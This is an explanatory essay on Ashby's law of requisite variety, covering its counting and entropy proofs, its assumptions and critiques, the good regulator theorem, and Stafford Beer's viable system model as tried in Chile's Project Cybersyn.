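# Ashby's law of requisite variety and its use in arguments about regulating complex AI

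## What the law says and how it is proved

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about how far a regulator, such as a thermostat, an animal or a manager, can keep results steady while conditions change. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used a short counting argument to prove that a regulator with few responses can narrow the effects of many disturbances only so far, and gave a formula for the limit. The British management theorist Stafford Beer built a theory of organisation on the law, and Chile's government tried out his ideas in the early 1970s. The law is now also used to argue that people cannot oversee AI systems more complex than themselves. Many who invoke it have in mind a broader and less exact claim than the theorem, that a controller must be as complex as whatever it controls.

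W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive (2008) lists the law first among the achievements that made his name. His own list of posts, also in the archive, begins with clinical work for the London County Council in 1930 and includes twelve years, from 1947 to 1959, as Director of Research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester. He wrote the book there, and his purpose was partly medical. Its preface explains that he wanted the principles for restoring normal function to a patient "of fearful complexity". He also kept a journal, which ran to over 7,000 pages according to Pledge (2016), a curator at the British Library.

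Ashby worked in cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had defined as "the science of control and communication, in the animal and the machine". For Ashby this meant a theory of machines that studies how they behave and ignores their levers and cogs. When an ovum grows into a rabbit, a physiologist might ask where the energy comes from, while a cyberneticist asks why the result is a rabbit and not a dog or a fish. That second question makes sense only in relation to a set of possible outcomes, so the field needed a way to measure such sets.

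### Variety and regulation

That measure is variety, the number of distinguishable elements in a set. Ashby's example is the series c b c a c c a b c b b a, which has twelve letters but a variety of three, because it contains only a, b and c. The count depends on which differences the observer can distinguish. If a semaphore has two arms and each can take eight positions, someone standing near it can distinguish 64 combinations. A distant observer who cannot tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36. Anyone who claims that one system has more variety than another therefore has to specify who is counting and what differences they can see.

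Variety can also mean the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct elements, measured in bits. A set of two has 1 bit of variety, a pack of 52 cards has about 5.7, and a set whose elements are all alike has none. Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. If a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick but not their sex (3 bits), and the farmer's wife can distinguish only their sex (1 bit), together they can sort the chicks into 16 classes (4 bits).

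Regulation starts from the essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to survive. Firms and societies have them too. A disturbance is an event that would change the outcome if nothing responded to it. The regulator is whatever chooses the response, and the disturbance and response together produce the outcome. The goal is the set of acceptable outcomes.

In a water-bath with a thermostat, the essential variable is the temperature, and the goal might be to keep it between 36 and 37°C. Cold draughts, added cold water and cold objects dropped into the bath are disturbances. The thermostat and its heater make up the regulator. Ashby imagined testing two such baths for a day before buying one. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no clue to what happened to it, since a good regulator stops information about disturbances from reaching the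 essential variables. The record of a bath stuck at 50°C would also contain no such information, but the bath would be useless. A regulator has to keep the essential variables within a narrow range and keep that range in the right place, and the law concerns the first task.

Some defences, such as a tortoise's shell, block disturbances passively. A fencer without armour must instead watch the opponent, gather information about each attack, and meet it with a parry that fits. If this succeeds, the fencer's blood volume stays within normal limits, as it would have without a duel. The response must change with the disturbance, which raises the question of how many different responses the fencer needs.

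### A game between D and R

Ashby set up a game between two players, D for the disturbance and R for the regulator, who can both see a table of letters. D moves first and picks a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the outcome is the letter where the row and column meet. R is trying to get the letter a.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

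R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force b (with α, γ and β respectively) or c (with γ, β and α), so R has complete control of the outcome. This control depends on seeing D's move first. If R had to commit to β in advance, D could produce a, c or b by playing 1, 2 or 3 respectively.

The table stands for everything the regulator has to take as given, such as how fast the bath loses heat or how far a sword reaches. The table matters as much as the number of moves. In another of Ashby's tables, with five rows and four columns, R can always get a, can get b against only some of D's moves, and can never get c, because c is not in any cell.

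### The proof

No useful limit holds for every possible table. If one column held the same outcome all the way down, R could play that column for ever without looking at D's move. Ashby therefore proved the law for tables in which no column repeats an outcome (repeats make R's task easier, and he worked out by how much). In such a table, an R that never changes its response lets the full variety of D through. Ashby's example has nine rows and three columns. With the columns in reverse order, which makes no difference to the argument, it looks like this:

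| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | e | k |
| 3 | a | k | m |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | d | j |
| 8 | j | p | a |
| 9 | h | n | l |

Suppose R chooses a strategy that assigns one response to each of D's nine moves. R has only three responses, so it must use at least one of them for three or more moves; using each for at most two would cover only six. Moves that share a response lead to cells in the same column, and no column contains the same outcome twice, so these moves produce at least three different outcomes, whatever strategy R chooses.

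Nothing in this depends on the numbers nine and three. Write |D| for the number of disturbances and |R| for the number of responses. Some response must serve at least |D|/|R| disturbances, those disturbances all end differently, and so:

number of outcomes ≥ |D| / |R|

In his own proof, Ashby makes the same count from the other direction. R tries to keep a single outcome for as long as possible. That outcome appears at most once in each column, so R must use a new column for each row, and after three rows no columns are left. In the table above, R can get k from the first three rows by playing α, γ and β, but the fourth row forces a new outcome.

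The formula gives a minimum number of outcomes, but R cannot always reach it. For this table the formula would allow three, but R must accept at least five because no two of rows 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 share an outcome. R can achieve five with k for rows 1 to 3, b for row 4, c for row 5, h for rows 6 and 9, and j for rows 7 and 8. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for regulation but not sufficient, because the responses also have to do the right things.

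The law does not depend on experiment. Ashby compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, and he pointed out that no new device or electronic circuit could overturn it. Experiments can only supply the table, so anyone who doubts an application of the law to a real case should check which events are counted as disturbances, which responses really exist, and which outcomes differ in a way that matters.

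In bits, division becomes subtraction. With V for variety measured in this way, the law reads:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

A regulator that faces 1,024 possible disturbances (10 bits) and must hold the results to 4 outcomes (2 bits) needs at least 8 bits of response, or 256 distinct responses, since 1,024 divided by 256 is 4. Holding the results to a single outcome would take all 10 bits, or 1,024 responses. Because each bit is a factor of two, a shortfall measured in bits can look smaller than it is. If the regulator in the first case were one bit short, it would have 128 responses and could hold the results to 8 outcomes at best.

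Ashby admitted that in simple cases the law is hardly worth stating. If a press photographer wants uniform negatives of twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance, the camera obviously needs at least twenty settings. Ashby expected the law to be useful in very large systems, where nobody can see the answer by inspection.

### Entropy and the correction channel

Counting disturbances gives one that happens every minute the same weight as one that happens once in a century. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, took frequency into account with entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, about what a source will produce next. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave the example of a source that produces A half of the time, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, while the variety of the four letters is 2 bits.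 The two would be equal only if all four letters were equally likely.

Ashby proved the law again in these terms. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. The ban on repeats within a column becomes the condition that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). The proof is then one chain:

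H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The two sides of the equals sign are both the joint uncertainty of D and R, reckoned in different orders. The first inequality is the condition just given. The second holds because knowing the response can never, on average, make the outcome more uncertain. Rearranging gives:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The floor is lowest when H(R|D) is zero, which means that each disturbance determines the response. It then equals H(D) − H(R), as before. The extra term accounts for variety in the responses that serves no purpose. A regulator that picks its responses at random may have a large H(R), but its H(R|D) is equally large, so the two cancel and the outcomes can be as uncertain as the disturbances.

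The relevant quantity is therefore H(R) − H(R|D), the amount of information that the responses carry about the disturbances. Shannon used this quantity for a channel's transmission rate, and defined channel capacity as the highest rate a channel can reach. So a regulator can reduce the uncertainty of the outcome by at most its capacity as a channel from disturbance to response.

One of Ashby's exercises gives a numerical example. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in all. Ten signallers bring in the general's intelligence, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, less than six per cent of what complete regulation would require. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could not achieve complete regulation, because the general can dictate orders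 at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. A regulator can therefore fail because it learns too little or because it can do too little about what it has learned.

Shannon had already proved a very similar result about telephone and telegraph lines in Theorem 10 of his 1948 paper. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and noise flips one in every hundred. An observer compares what was sent with what was received and sends the receiver corrections along a second line, called the correction channel. There are only ten errors a second, but the received message is missing 81 bits of information a second because the receiver does not know where the errors are. Theorem 10 states that the correction channel can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if its capacity is at least 81 bits a second, but not if it is lower.

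Ashby applied Shannon's theorem to regulation by replacing noise with "disturbance" and the correction channel with "regulator". The message to deliver is constancy, which has an entropy of zero. Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, recalled that he first found the law in work on biology and noticed its connection to Shannon's theorem afterwards.

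Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, calls Shannon's Theorem 10 "an isomorph" of the law. That seems right for the half of the theorem that rules out correcting nearly all errors when the correction channel is too small. The other half guarantees that a large enough channel can correct them, and Ashby's law contains no such guarantee. Shannon's engineers can choose any code, but a regulator has to work with the table it is given, which is why R cannot get below five outcomes in the nine-row game.

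### "Destroy" and "absorb"

After stating the law in symbols, Ashby restated it "more picturesquely" as "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D", and then more briefly as "variety can destroy variety". The version commonly used today, "variety absorbs variety", is Beer's. The change of verb matters little, although "destroy" is closer to the mathematics, in which the number of possible outcomes falls. "Only complexity absorbs complexity" is often attributed to Ashby, apparently by mistake.

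That last change, from variety to complexity, does alter the claim. The journal *Emergence: Complexity and Organization* reprinted Ashby (1968), *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety*, with an introduction whose writer complained that many references to the law either have little to do with what Ashby wrote or distort it. Replacing variety with complexity is an easy way to distort it. Complexity can refer to the number of parts in a system, the connections between them or the difficulty of understanding the whole, and none of these appears in the proof. The proof compares the number of responses with the number of disturbances and the number of outcomes the regulator can tolerate. The regulator does not always need as many responses as there are disturbances. In the 10-bit example it has only a quarter as many, which can be enough because four different outcomes are acceptable.

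## What the law assumes, and how a limited regulator can still succeed

Ashby proved the law only for tables in which no column repeats an outcome, meaning that two disturbances met with the same response always lead to different outcomes. He adopted this rule to exclude games that were uninteresting because the regulator could win too easily, but a lot of real regulation is easy in this way, as when the same coat keeps out both a north wind and an east wind.

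The earlier five-row table shows how much the rule matters. One of its four columns, γ, has the outcome a in four of its five cells. R can therefore get a every time with only two responses, answering four of D's moves with γ and the fifth with β. If no column had repeated an outcome, R would have needed five responses.

Ashby's correction for repeats is simple. Suppose that no outcome appears more than k times in any column. One response can then hold up to k disturbances to the same outcome, and the limit becomes:

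number of outcomes ≥ |D| / (k × |R|)

In bits, this lowers the old limit by a further log₂ k. In the five-row table, k is 4 and R uses two responses, so the formula gives 5/8, and a single outcome is possible.

### Good and bad outcomes

In his 1958 paper, Ashby used a table that breaks the rule, and he classed outcomes a and b as good and the rest as bad.

| Disturbance | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
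| d1 | c | a | d |
| d2 | b | d | a |
| d3 | c | d | c |
| d4 | a | a | b |
| d5 | d | b | b |

R cannot succeed against d3, because that row contains no good outcome. R can handle the other four disturbances with r2 and r3 alone, using r2 against d1, r3 against d2, and either against d4 and d5. One response would not be enough, since only r2 works against d1 and it fails against d2.

Requisite variety here is the smallest number of responses needed to have an acceptable one for every disturbance. That number is two for the table without d3, but if d3 is included, even all three responses are not enough.

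The original law is a special case of this definition. If there are g good outcomes and no column repeats any of them, each response can deal with at most g disturbances, so R needs at least |D|/g responses. Once outcomes repeat, the number of disturbances is a poor guide to whether R can succeed. A thousand more disturbances with rows like d4's would not require any new response, while a hundred new responses would not help R against d3 if they all led to c or d.

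### Buffering

Outcomes often repeat because something passive weakens the disturbances before R has to act. Seals have blubber, trees have bark, and a water-bath can have thick insulation. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this buffering and give it its own term, K:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

K plays the same role as log₂ k in Ashby's correction. In an earlier example, a regulator faced 10 bits of disturbance and could tolerate 2 bits of outcome, so it needed 8 bits of response. With 3 bits of buffering it might need only 5, which is 32 responses instead of 256. But blubber and insulation use material and take up space, and they help only against the kinds of disturbance they block.

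Heylighen and Joslyn use K to reject a stronger version of the law, under which a controller needs at least as much variety as the perturbations it faces. They say this version is frequently cited. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, which is normally enough to find food and escape many kinds of poison. They attribute its success to the spontaneous loss of variety from buffering. The smallest-set definition explains it more simply. Moving on is an acceptable response to every poison and staying near is acceptable for every food, so two responses are enough. The bacterium does badly only where neither action helps, for instance if the poison is everywhere it can reach.

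The same entry advises systems to maximise their internal variety because the disturbances they might meet are unlimited, but this advice does not follow from the law. In the 1958 table, r1 adds nothing for a regulator that already has r2 and r3, and a real regulator would have to maintain the extra response and choose when to use it.

### Regulation by error

Ashby's game also assumes that R sees D's move before replying, as a mouse may see a cat in time to reach its hole. A thermostat, by contrast, cannot detect someone approaching with a cold flask, so it switches the heater on only when the water has begun to cool. Ashby called this an error-controlled regulator, since it detects a disturbance only through the error the disturbance has already caused.

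Such a regulator cannot be perfect. Suppose that R's response depends only on the outcome, and that two disturbances produced the same outcome. R would then give the same response to both, so one column would contain the same outcome twice, which the rule forbids. Each disturbance must therefore produce a different outcome, which means R achieves no regulation.

Ashby also gave a less formal argument. An error-controlled regulator gets its information about disturbances through the variable it is meant to hold steady. The better it holds that variable, the less information it receives, and if it succeeded completely it would receive none.

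Thermostats work anyway because temperature is continuous and a small error does little harm. The water cools by a fraction of a degree, and the heater then prevents a larger drop. In the same way, an animal can become thirsty, drink, and recover long before it would die of dehydration. But some damage always occurs before this kind of regulator acts. If the first error would be fatal, the regulator needs advance warning, and Ashby pointed out that many systems have ways of getting it faster. Nerve fibres develop sheaths that speed up their signals, and merchants cable ahead so that a port can prepare for a perishable cargo. Shivering can start after body temperature falls, or beforehand at the sight of something cold.

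### Ashby's advice for very complex systems

Ashby expected the law to matter most when the regulator is much smaller than the system it faces. A psychotherapist, for example, tries to regulate a brain about as large as the therapist's own. If the regulator's capacity is fixed, rearranging it internally cannot increase how much it can regulate, so it has to choose where to use that capacity. An ecologist might control outbreaks of a disease and let its slower spread continue. In his book and the 1958 paper, Ashby suggested several ways in which such regulators can still succeed.

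One way a limited regulator can succeed is to pursue a simple goal. A patient's body can be in an enormous number of states, but a doctor can ask "has the patient recovered?", which has only two answers. Many states count as recovery, so one treatment can succeed in many different cases. But whatever the question leaves out goes unregulated, so a patient with a limp may still count as recovered. A simple goal can also be hard to achieve. In the 1958 table, "get a or b" is a simple goal, but R has no response to d3 that achieves it.

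A regulator can also control a system without understanding it. In the telephone exchanges of Ashby's day, a selector looked for a line by trying each one in turn until it reached a free one, without any theory of who was calling whom. Trial and error takes time, and it requires that the wrong attempts do no serious harm. Someone who finds a remedy this way also has little idea when it will stop working.

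The disturbances may be less varied than they look. Ashby's water-bath might face 400 disturbances in a year, each of them a cold draught, sunshine or a cold object. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many to prepare for separately, but a machine with three rules, one for each kind of disturbance, can deal with all of them. Ashby called such patterns constraints, and thought that finding one was the only hope for a regulator that could not increase its capacity or use any other method. A regulator that relies on a constraint is in danger if the constraint later disappears.

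An organised team can do more than any one of its members. If each of ten people can independently choose among eight responses (3 bits), the team has 30 bits. It has only 3 if all ten must do the same thing, and it loses some capacity whenever members have to spend time informing one another. Having many followers does not increase a leader's own capacity. Ashby calculated that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, which people commonly described as total, was "just 1 man-power", although he added that this would have to be tested in the future.

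Ashby's most ambitious suggestion, which he called amplifying regulation, is that a limited regulator can select or build another that regulates more than the first could. Suppose the mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second and threatens someone's apparatus. Nobody could correct this by hand, but if a manufacturer's catalogue lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer, the owner can order the stabiliser. Choosing one item from three involves about 1.6 bits of selection, and the stabiliser then provides far more bits of regulation over a year.

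Ashby also calculated the gain for a water-bath that needs 100 corrections a day, each either up or down. A year's regulation takes 36,500 bits. Someone who builds a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of correct design choices has amplified their regulation about 36 times. Similarly, twenty men who could never keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity by hand might keep 2,000 air-conditioners in working order.

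This does not break the law of requisite variety, just as a crane does not break the law of conservation of energy when its driver lifts a locomotive with one hand on a lever. The driver draws on a separate supply of power, as the amplified regulator does with selection. For example, the manufacturer had already worked out how to stabilise a voltage, and each air-conditioner measures the temperature of its room directly, so no mechanic has to read it.

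The owner becomes dependent on that supply and must also choose correctly. Ashby accepted that making a good regulator is itself an act of regulation. A buyer who could not tell a stabiliser from a frequency changer would get the right one only by luck.

A large number of candidates need not be an obstacle if the chooser can rule them out in groups. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ he estimated were in the visible universe. Checking a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that the number would not fit across a page, while halving the possibilities once a second would take just over four minutes.

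The same shortcut can help in designing a machine. A machine with 50 controls, each with 25 settings, has about 10⁷⁰ possible arrangements. If each control affects only its own part of the machine, the designer can adjust them one at a time and needs at most 1,250 trials. If every control affects every part, the designer may not have this shortcut.

Near the end of the book, Ashby wondered whether people could use amplification to build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" for society's ills. He closed by claiming that intellectual power can be amplified too, since solving a problem largely means selecting the right answer.

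### A "limited tautology"

The many ways round the limit make it reasonable to question whether requisite variety is a law. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that it is "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". He thought that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers. He still allowed that requisite variety is one of several strategies and might suit some situations.

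Much of this is right, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Ashby never offered the law as an empirical truth, and every theorem is a tautology in the sense that its premises contain its conclusion. "Limited" is also fair, because the law in its simplest form covers only tables without repeats. A regulator that succeeds with too few responses shows that one of the theorem's conditions fails in that case, not that the theorem is false, and it is useful to find out which condition. The stronger part of Dewhurst's argument is his practical warning that an engineer who believes only more responses can help may never think of adding insulation.

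### From variety to complexity

Large systems tend to be difficult to regulate because more parts usually bring more sources of disturbance, but Ashby considered size in itself irrelevant to that difficulty. Later writers have often replaced variety with complexity, some for better reasons than others.

A plain count of states ignores scale. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) notes that Ashby's proof assumes each state of the environment needs a different state of the system. It then points out that a large control system need not respond to a microscopic change, and that a large enough force may defeat any response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) likewise calls for a version of the law that accounts for scale.

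*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) defines complexity so that a system that matches its environment must have at least as much of it as the environment at every scale. In its example, two rooms each have a thermostat. If the rooms need heat at different times, the thermostats must be able to act independently, and if the rooms need heat together, the thermostats must act together. Accounting for scale is useful because two regulators with the same total variety can differ in how well their parts coordinate. But the result still depends on Ashby's condition, which is now part of the definition of "match". The thermostats match the rooms only if each thermostat's state leaves no uncertainty about what its room needs. A regulator that can treat many different needs alike does not have to match its environment this closely.

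Other papers use "variety" and "complexity" as synonyms. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) states that it will use them interchangeably, which does little harm as long as complexity means only a large number of possibilities. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, goes further. He credits the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam with noticing that variety can be a synonym of complexity, and proposes a "law of requisite complexity", under which an efficient active controller must be at least as complex as what it controls.

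Gershenson presents this as a generalisation of Ashby's law, but his own definition of complexity makes that hard to accept. He multiplies a measure of unpredictability by a measure of order, so complexity is lowest when a system is either completely regular or completely random. If 1,024 disturbances are all equally likely, they are as unpredictable as possible, and under Ashby's conditions they place the greatest demand on a regulator. Yet their complexity is minimal on Gershenson's measure, so his law would require almost nothing of the regulator.

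His evidence comes from traffic lights. Lights that adapt to passing vehicles performed close to a theoretical optimum, and did worst at the traffic densities where their complexity was lower than that of the traffic. The result supports adaptive traffic lights, but it cannot establish a requirement for every controller.

A statement of the law can also omit the condition but keep the word "variety". *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states as a theorem that complete control of a system E by a regulator R requires V(R) ≥ V(E). It adds that the variety left in the outcome is at least V(E) − V(R). It does not mention repeated outcomes. Ashby's five-row table is a counterexample if E's variety is the variety of the disturbances. The theorem then implies that two responses against five disturbances leave at least 1.3 bits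 of variety, but in the table R can leave none.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a related theorem in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a title that has become a slogan. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains what they proved. A system is in some random state, the regulator sees that state exactly and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible and uses no unnecessary randomness.

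A good regulator's response is a fixed function of the system's state. If the regulator instead tossed a coin in some state between two responses with different outcomes, it could do better by choosing, every time that state occurred, the response whose outcome is already more likely overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy. If the two responses have the same outcome, the coin toss is unnecessary.

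This result adds to the law of requisite variety because it holds for any table, with or without repeats. It does not show that a regulator needs a model in the ordinary sense, because a fixed function can be constant. If every entry in a column is the same outcome, a regulator that always plays that column satisfies the theorem while carrying no information about the system. Its responses must identify the state only when different states need different responses. Ashby's rule against repeats guarantees this for a regulator that holds a single outcome, so the slogan is most accurate in the cases where his original law is strictest.

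*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the theorem carefully, saying that an optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, which allows several states of the system to share one response. Other papers read it more loosely. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) take the theorem to mean that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system, and Ashby's law to mean that the two have similar amounts of variety. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the use of the theorem as evidence for machine consciousness but still accepts that every good regulator must contain a model, and gives the thermostat as an example. But an ordinary thermostat reacts to room temperature, which is the outcome, while the 1970 proof assumes a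 regulator that observes the system's state directly.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem for agents that sense only part of their surroundings. Whenever such an agent succeeds at regulation, an outside observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment, possibly trivial ones, and updating them as it senses more.

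## Stafford Beer's viable system model and Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer turned the law of requisite variety into a rule for designing organisations. In his view, a firm's customers, suppliers and rivals can always produce more kinds of event than the firm has ways of answering, and its staff and machines can always get into more states than its managers can follow. One of his principles of organisation holds that the varieties of the environment, the operations and the management tend to become equal whether or not anyone plans it. He thought managers should arrange for this to happen with the least cost and the least harm to people.

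Managers can close the gap in two ways. They can use attenuators, such as a monthly sales total or a rule that only large orders need approval, to reduce the variety that reaches them. They can also use variety amplifiers to increase the number of responses they can make. The main example is delegation, which lets ten branch heads deal with ten different problems at once by deciding for themselves.

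An attenuator does not always make a firm easier to regulate. A shoe shop that stops selling half sizes receives fewer kinds of order, but a monthly total only hides the differences between branches from the manager. By Ashby's reasoning, hiding them is harmless if one response suits all the hidden cases, or if someone lower in the firm handles them separately. Otherwise, the manager lacks the information needed to respond correctly.

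Suppose a chain has 100 shops, and on any day each shop is either in order or has one of three problems. Each shop has 2 bits of variety, so head office would need 200 bits a day to follow them all. If the shops solve every problem but one and report only that one, head office has to distinguish 300 possible messages, which takes about 8.2 bits. The shop managers handle the rest of the variety, and Beer's main argument for autonomy is that they can do this only if head office lets them act without asking.

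### The five systems

Beer set out the viable system model in *Brain of the Firm* (1972). He based it on the human nervous system and meant it to describe anything that can survive in a changing environment, whether a cell, a company or a state. The model has five parts, which he called System One to System Five. A company that owns several bakeries can illustrate them.

System One is the bakeries themselves. They face most of the variety, such as late flour, broken ovens and a sudden demand for rolls, and each bakery has to deal with its own problems.

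System Two coordinates the operating units. If two bakeries book the same van for six in the morning, each has responded sensibly to its own customers but created a disturbance for the other. A shared timetable prevents such clashes and still lets each bakery decide what to bake.

System Three manages the company as a whole from day to day. It divides money and staff among the bakeries, sets the rules they must all follow, and takes on problems they cannot solve alone. It normally receives only summaries, so Beer gave it a separate channel for audits.

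System Four monitors the company's environment and plans ahead, so it handles the variety of possible futures, such as the arrival of a new competitor or a fall in demand for white bread. System Five decides what sort of company it is. When managers in System Three want to repair the ovens and those in System Four want to spend the money on a new product, System Five decides between them. Beer wanted Systems Three and Four to have equal variety, and System Five to absorb whatever they left unresolved.

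Beer also included alarms, which he called algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If a bakery's results depart from what it can achieve and the bakery does not correct this in time, an alarm goes to the level above.

The model repeats at every level. Each bakery has to survive in its own surroundings, so it needs its own five systems, and so does the group that owns the company. The repetition follows from the argument for autonomy, since a bakery that could not look ahead or settle its own disputes would keep passing those problems up to the company. Ashby's law supports the repetition, but it does not imply that there must be five systems. Beer took that number from his interpretation of the nervous system.

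In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), a history of Beer's work in Chile, Eden Medina explains that Beer defined control as self-regulation and rejected the usual idea of control as domination. He wanted the parts of an organisation to adjust to one another directly. In 1969 he told a UNESCO audience that a manager should change a system's structure rather than its internal behaviour. This is close to Ashby's idea of amplified regulation, in which a limited regulator builds a better one. Medina also writes that regulating a very complex system requires a regulator as flexible as the system. That claim is stronger than anything Ashby proved, and Beer's design does not depend on it, because most of the flexibility stays with the parts.

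### Chile's invitation

In July 1971 Beer received a letter from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with the third-highest post in CORFO, Chile's state development corporation. Salvador Allende, a socialist, had become president the year before, and CORFO was in charge of nationalizing industries. Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her book, that by the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's other most important industries. Flores wanted to know how cybernetics could help manage them. Beer replied that he would give up any of his retainer contracts for the chance, and he arrived in Santiago that November.

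The problem suited Beer's theory because a few officials had become responsible for a large number of unfamiliar factories, and the government had promised both to extend the state's reach and to preserve civil liberties. Beer proposed a system that would collect figures from the factories every day and direct officials' attention to the few that needed it. The project was later named Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy".

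Chile's national computer centre owned four mainframes and could give the team time on only one. To connect the factories to it, the team used telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and similar channels. The previous government had bought 400 of them in the 1960s and left them in storage, so the team did not have to import any while the United States was cutting off Chile's credit.

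Cybersyn had four components. Cybernet was the telex network, and Cyberstride was the software that examined the factories' figures. CHECO was a simulator of the Chilean economy, intended for testing policies before adopting them. The fourth was an operations room, where officials would see the results and decide what to do.

### From a factory to the ministry

Before a factory could take part, engineers had to draw a chart of its activities, choose what to measure and decide what range of values was normal. Beer's method compared three figures: what the factory was producing, what it could produce with its existing resources, and what it could produce if it developed those resources and removed obstacles.

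Suppose a cement works produces 400 tonnes a day, could produce 500 with its present equipment, and could reach 800 with investment. Its productivity is 400/500, or 0.8. Its latency, Beer's term for the ratio of present capability to potential, is 500/800, or 0.625. Multiplying the two gives its overall performance, 0.5. These ratios have no units, so an official can compare a cement works with a textile mill without knowing much about either.

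The works would send its figures by telex to CORFO, which passed them to the computer centre. Cyberstride then compared the new productivity figure with earlier ones. If it was still near 0.8, nobody needed to be told. If it had dropped to 0.6, the software used Bayesian forecasting, which revises probabilities as data arrive, to judge whether this was a single bad day, a lasting step down or the start of a trend.

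An alert about a real change was meant to go to the cement works first. If the works failed to solve the problem within a set time, the alert would go to the committee for its industry, then to CORFO, and finally to the ministry. The software was the attenuator in this design, and the delay protected the factory's autonomy.

Neither part worked as Beer had planned. Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days to get through, which the team called "almost real time". In an account quoted in *Beer's ideas*, the manager of a cement factory learned that a coal shortage might halt production, travelled to the mine and solved the problem in person. Cybersyn's warning arrived several days later.

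The manager had found out about the coal before it ran out, whereas Cyberstride used figures that were already out of date and then added its own delay. Beer's principles require information to circulate without delay, so Cybersyn failed by his own standard. Factories also had little reason to spend time on reports that gave them only outdated information.

The protection for autonomy was also weak. An online notebook entry, also called *Project Cybersyn* (2022), draws on Medina's book to show that staff sent alerts to the factory, the telex room at CORFO and Espejo's office at the same time. The waiting period therefore depended on officials choosing not to act on what they already knew.

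### What was running by 1973

The telex network was the most complete part of the project. The computer centre also ran Cyberstride, producing the first results in mid-March 1972 with a temporary version by the consulting firm Arthur Andersen while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. By then the team had grown from 10 people to 35.

CHECO and the operations room made less progress. The CHECO team built some models, but according to the notebook, Medina's book gives no sign that any decision-maker consulted them. Allende visited a prototype of the operations room at the end of 1972. The room's futuristic chairs and screens later became the best-known image of the project, but the screens showed slides, and graphic designers had to draw every chart by hand.

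Espejo mentions another criticism of the room, that it displayed a lot of information but offered few ways to send decisions out. He thinks this would be a fair complaint from someone who did not know the thinking behind the design, and he blames the fault on the rush of the last few months. In Ashby's terms the fault is serious, because a well-informed regulator still fails if, like the general in Ashby's example, it cannot issue orders fast enough.

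### The October strike

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government needed to keep food, fuel and raw materials moving throughout the country. Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including Allende and the cabinet, and linked it by telex to other centres for transport, industry, energy, banking, agriculture, health and the supply of goods. He also created a private telephone network of 84 numbers.

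Cybersyn's telex room, which had 20 machines, became the centre for industry. When a factory ran short of fuel, staff passed its message to others that could help. They also used the network to find available trucks and learn which roads were open. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive the strike.

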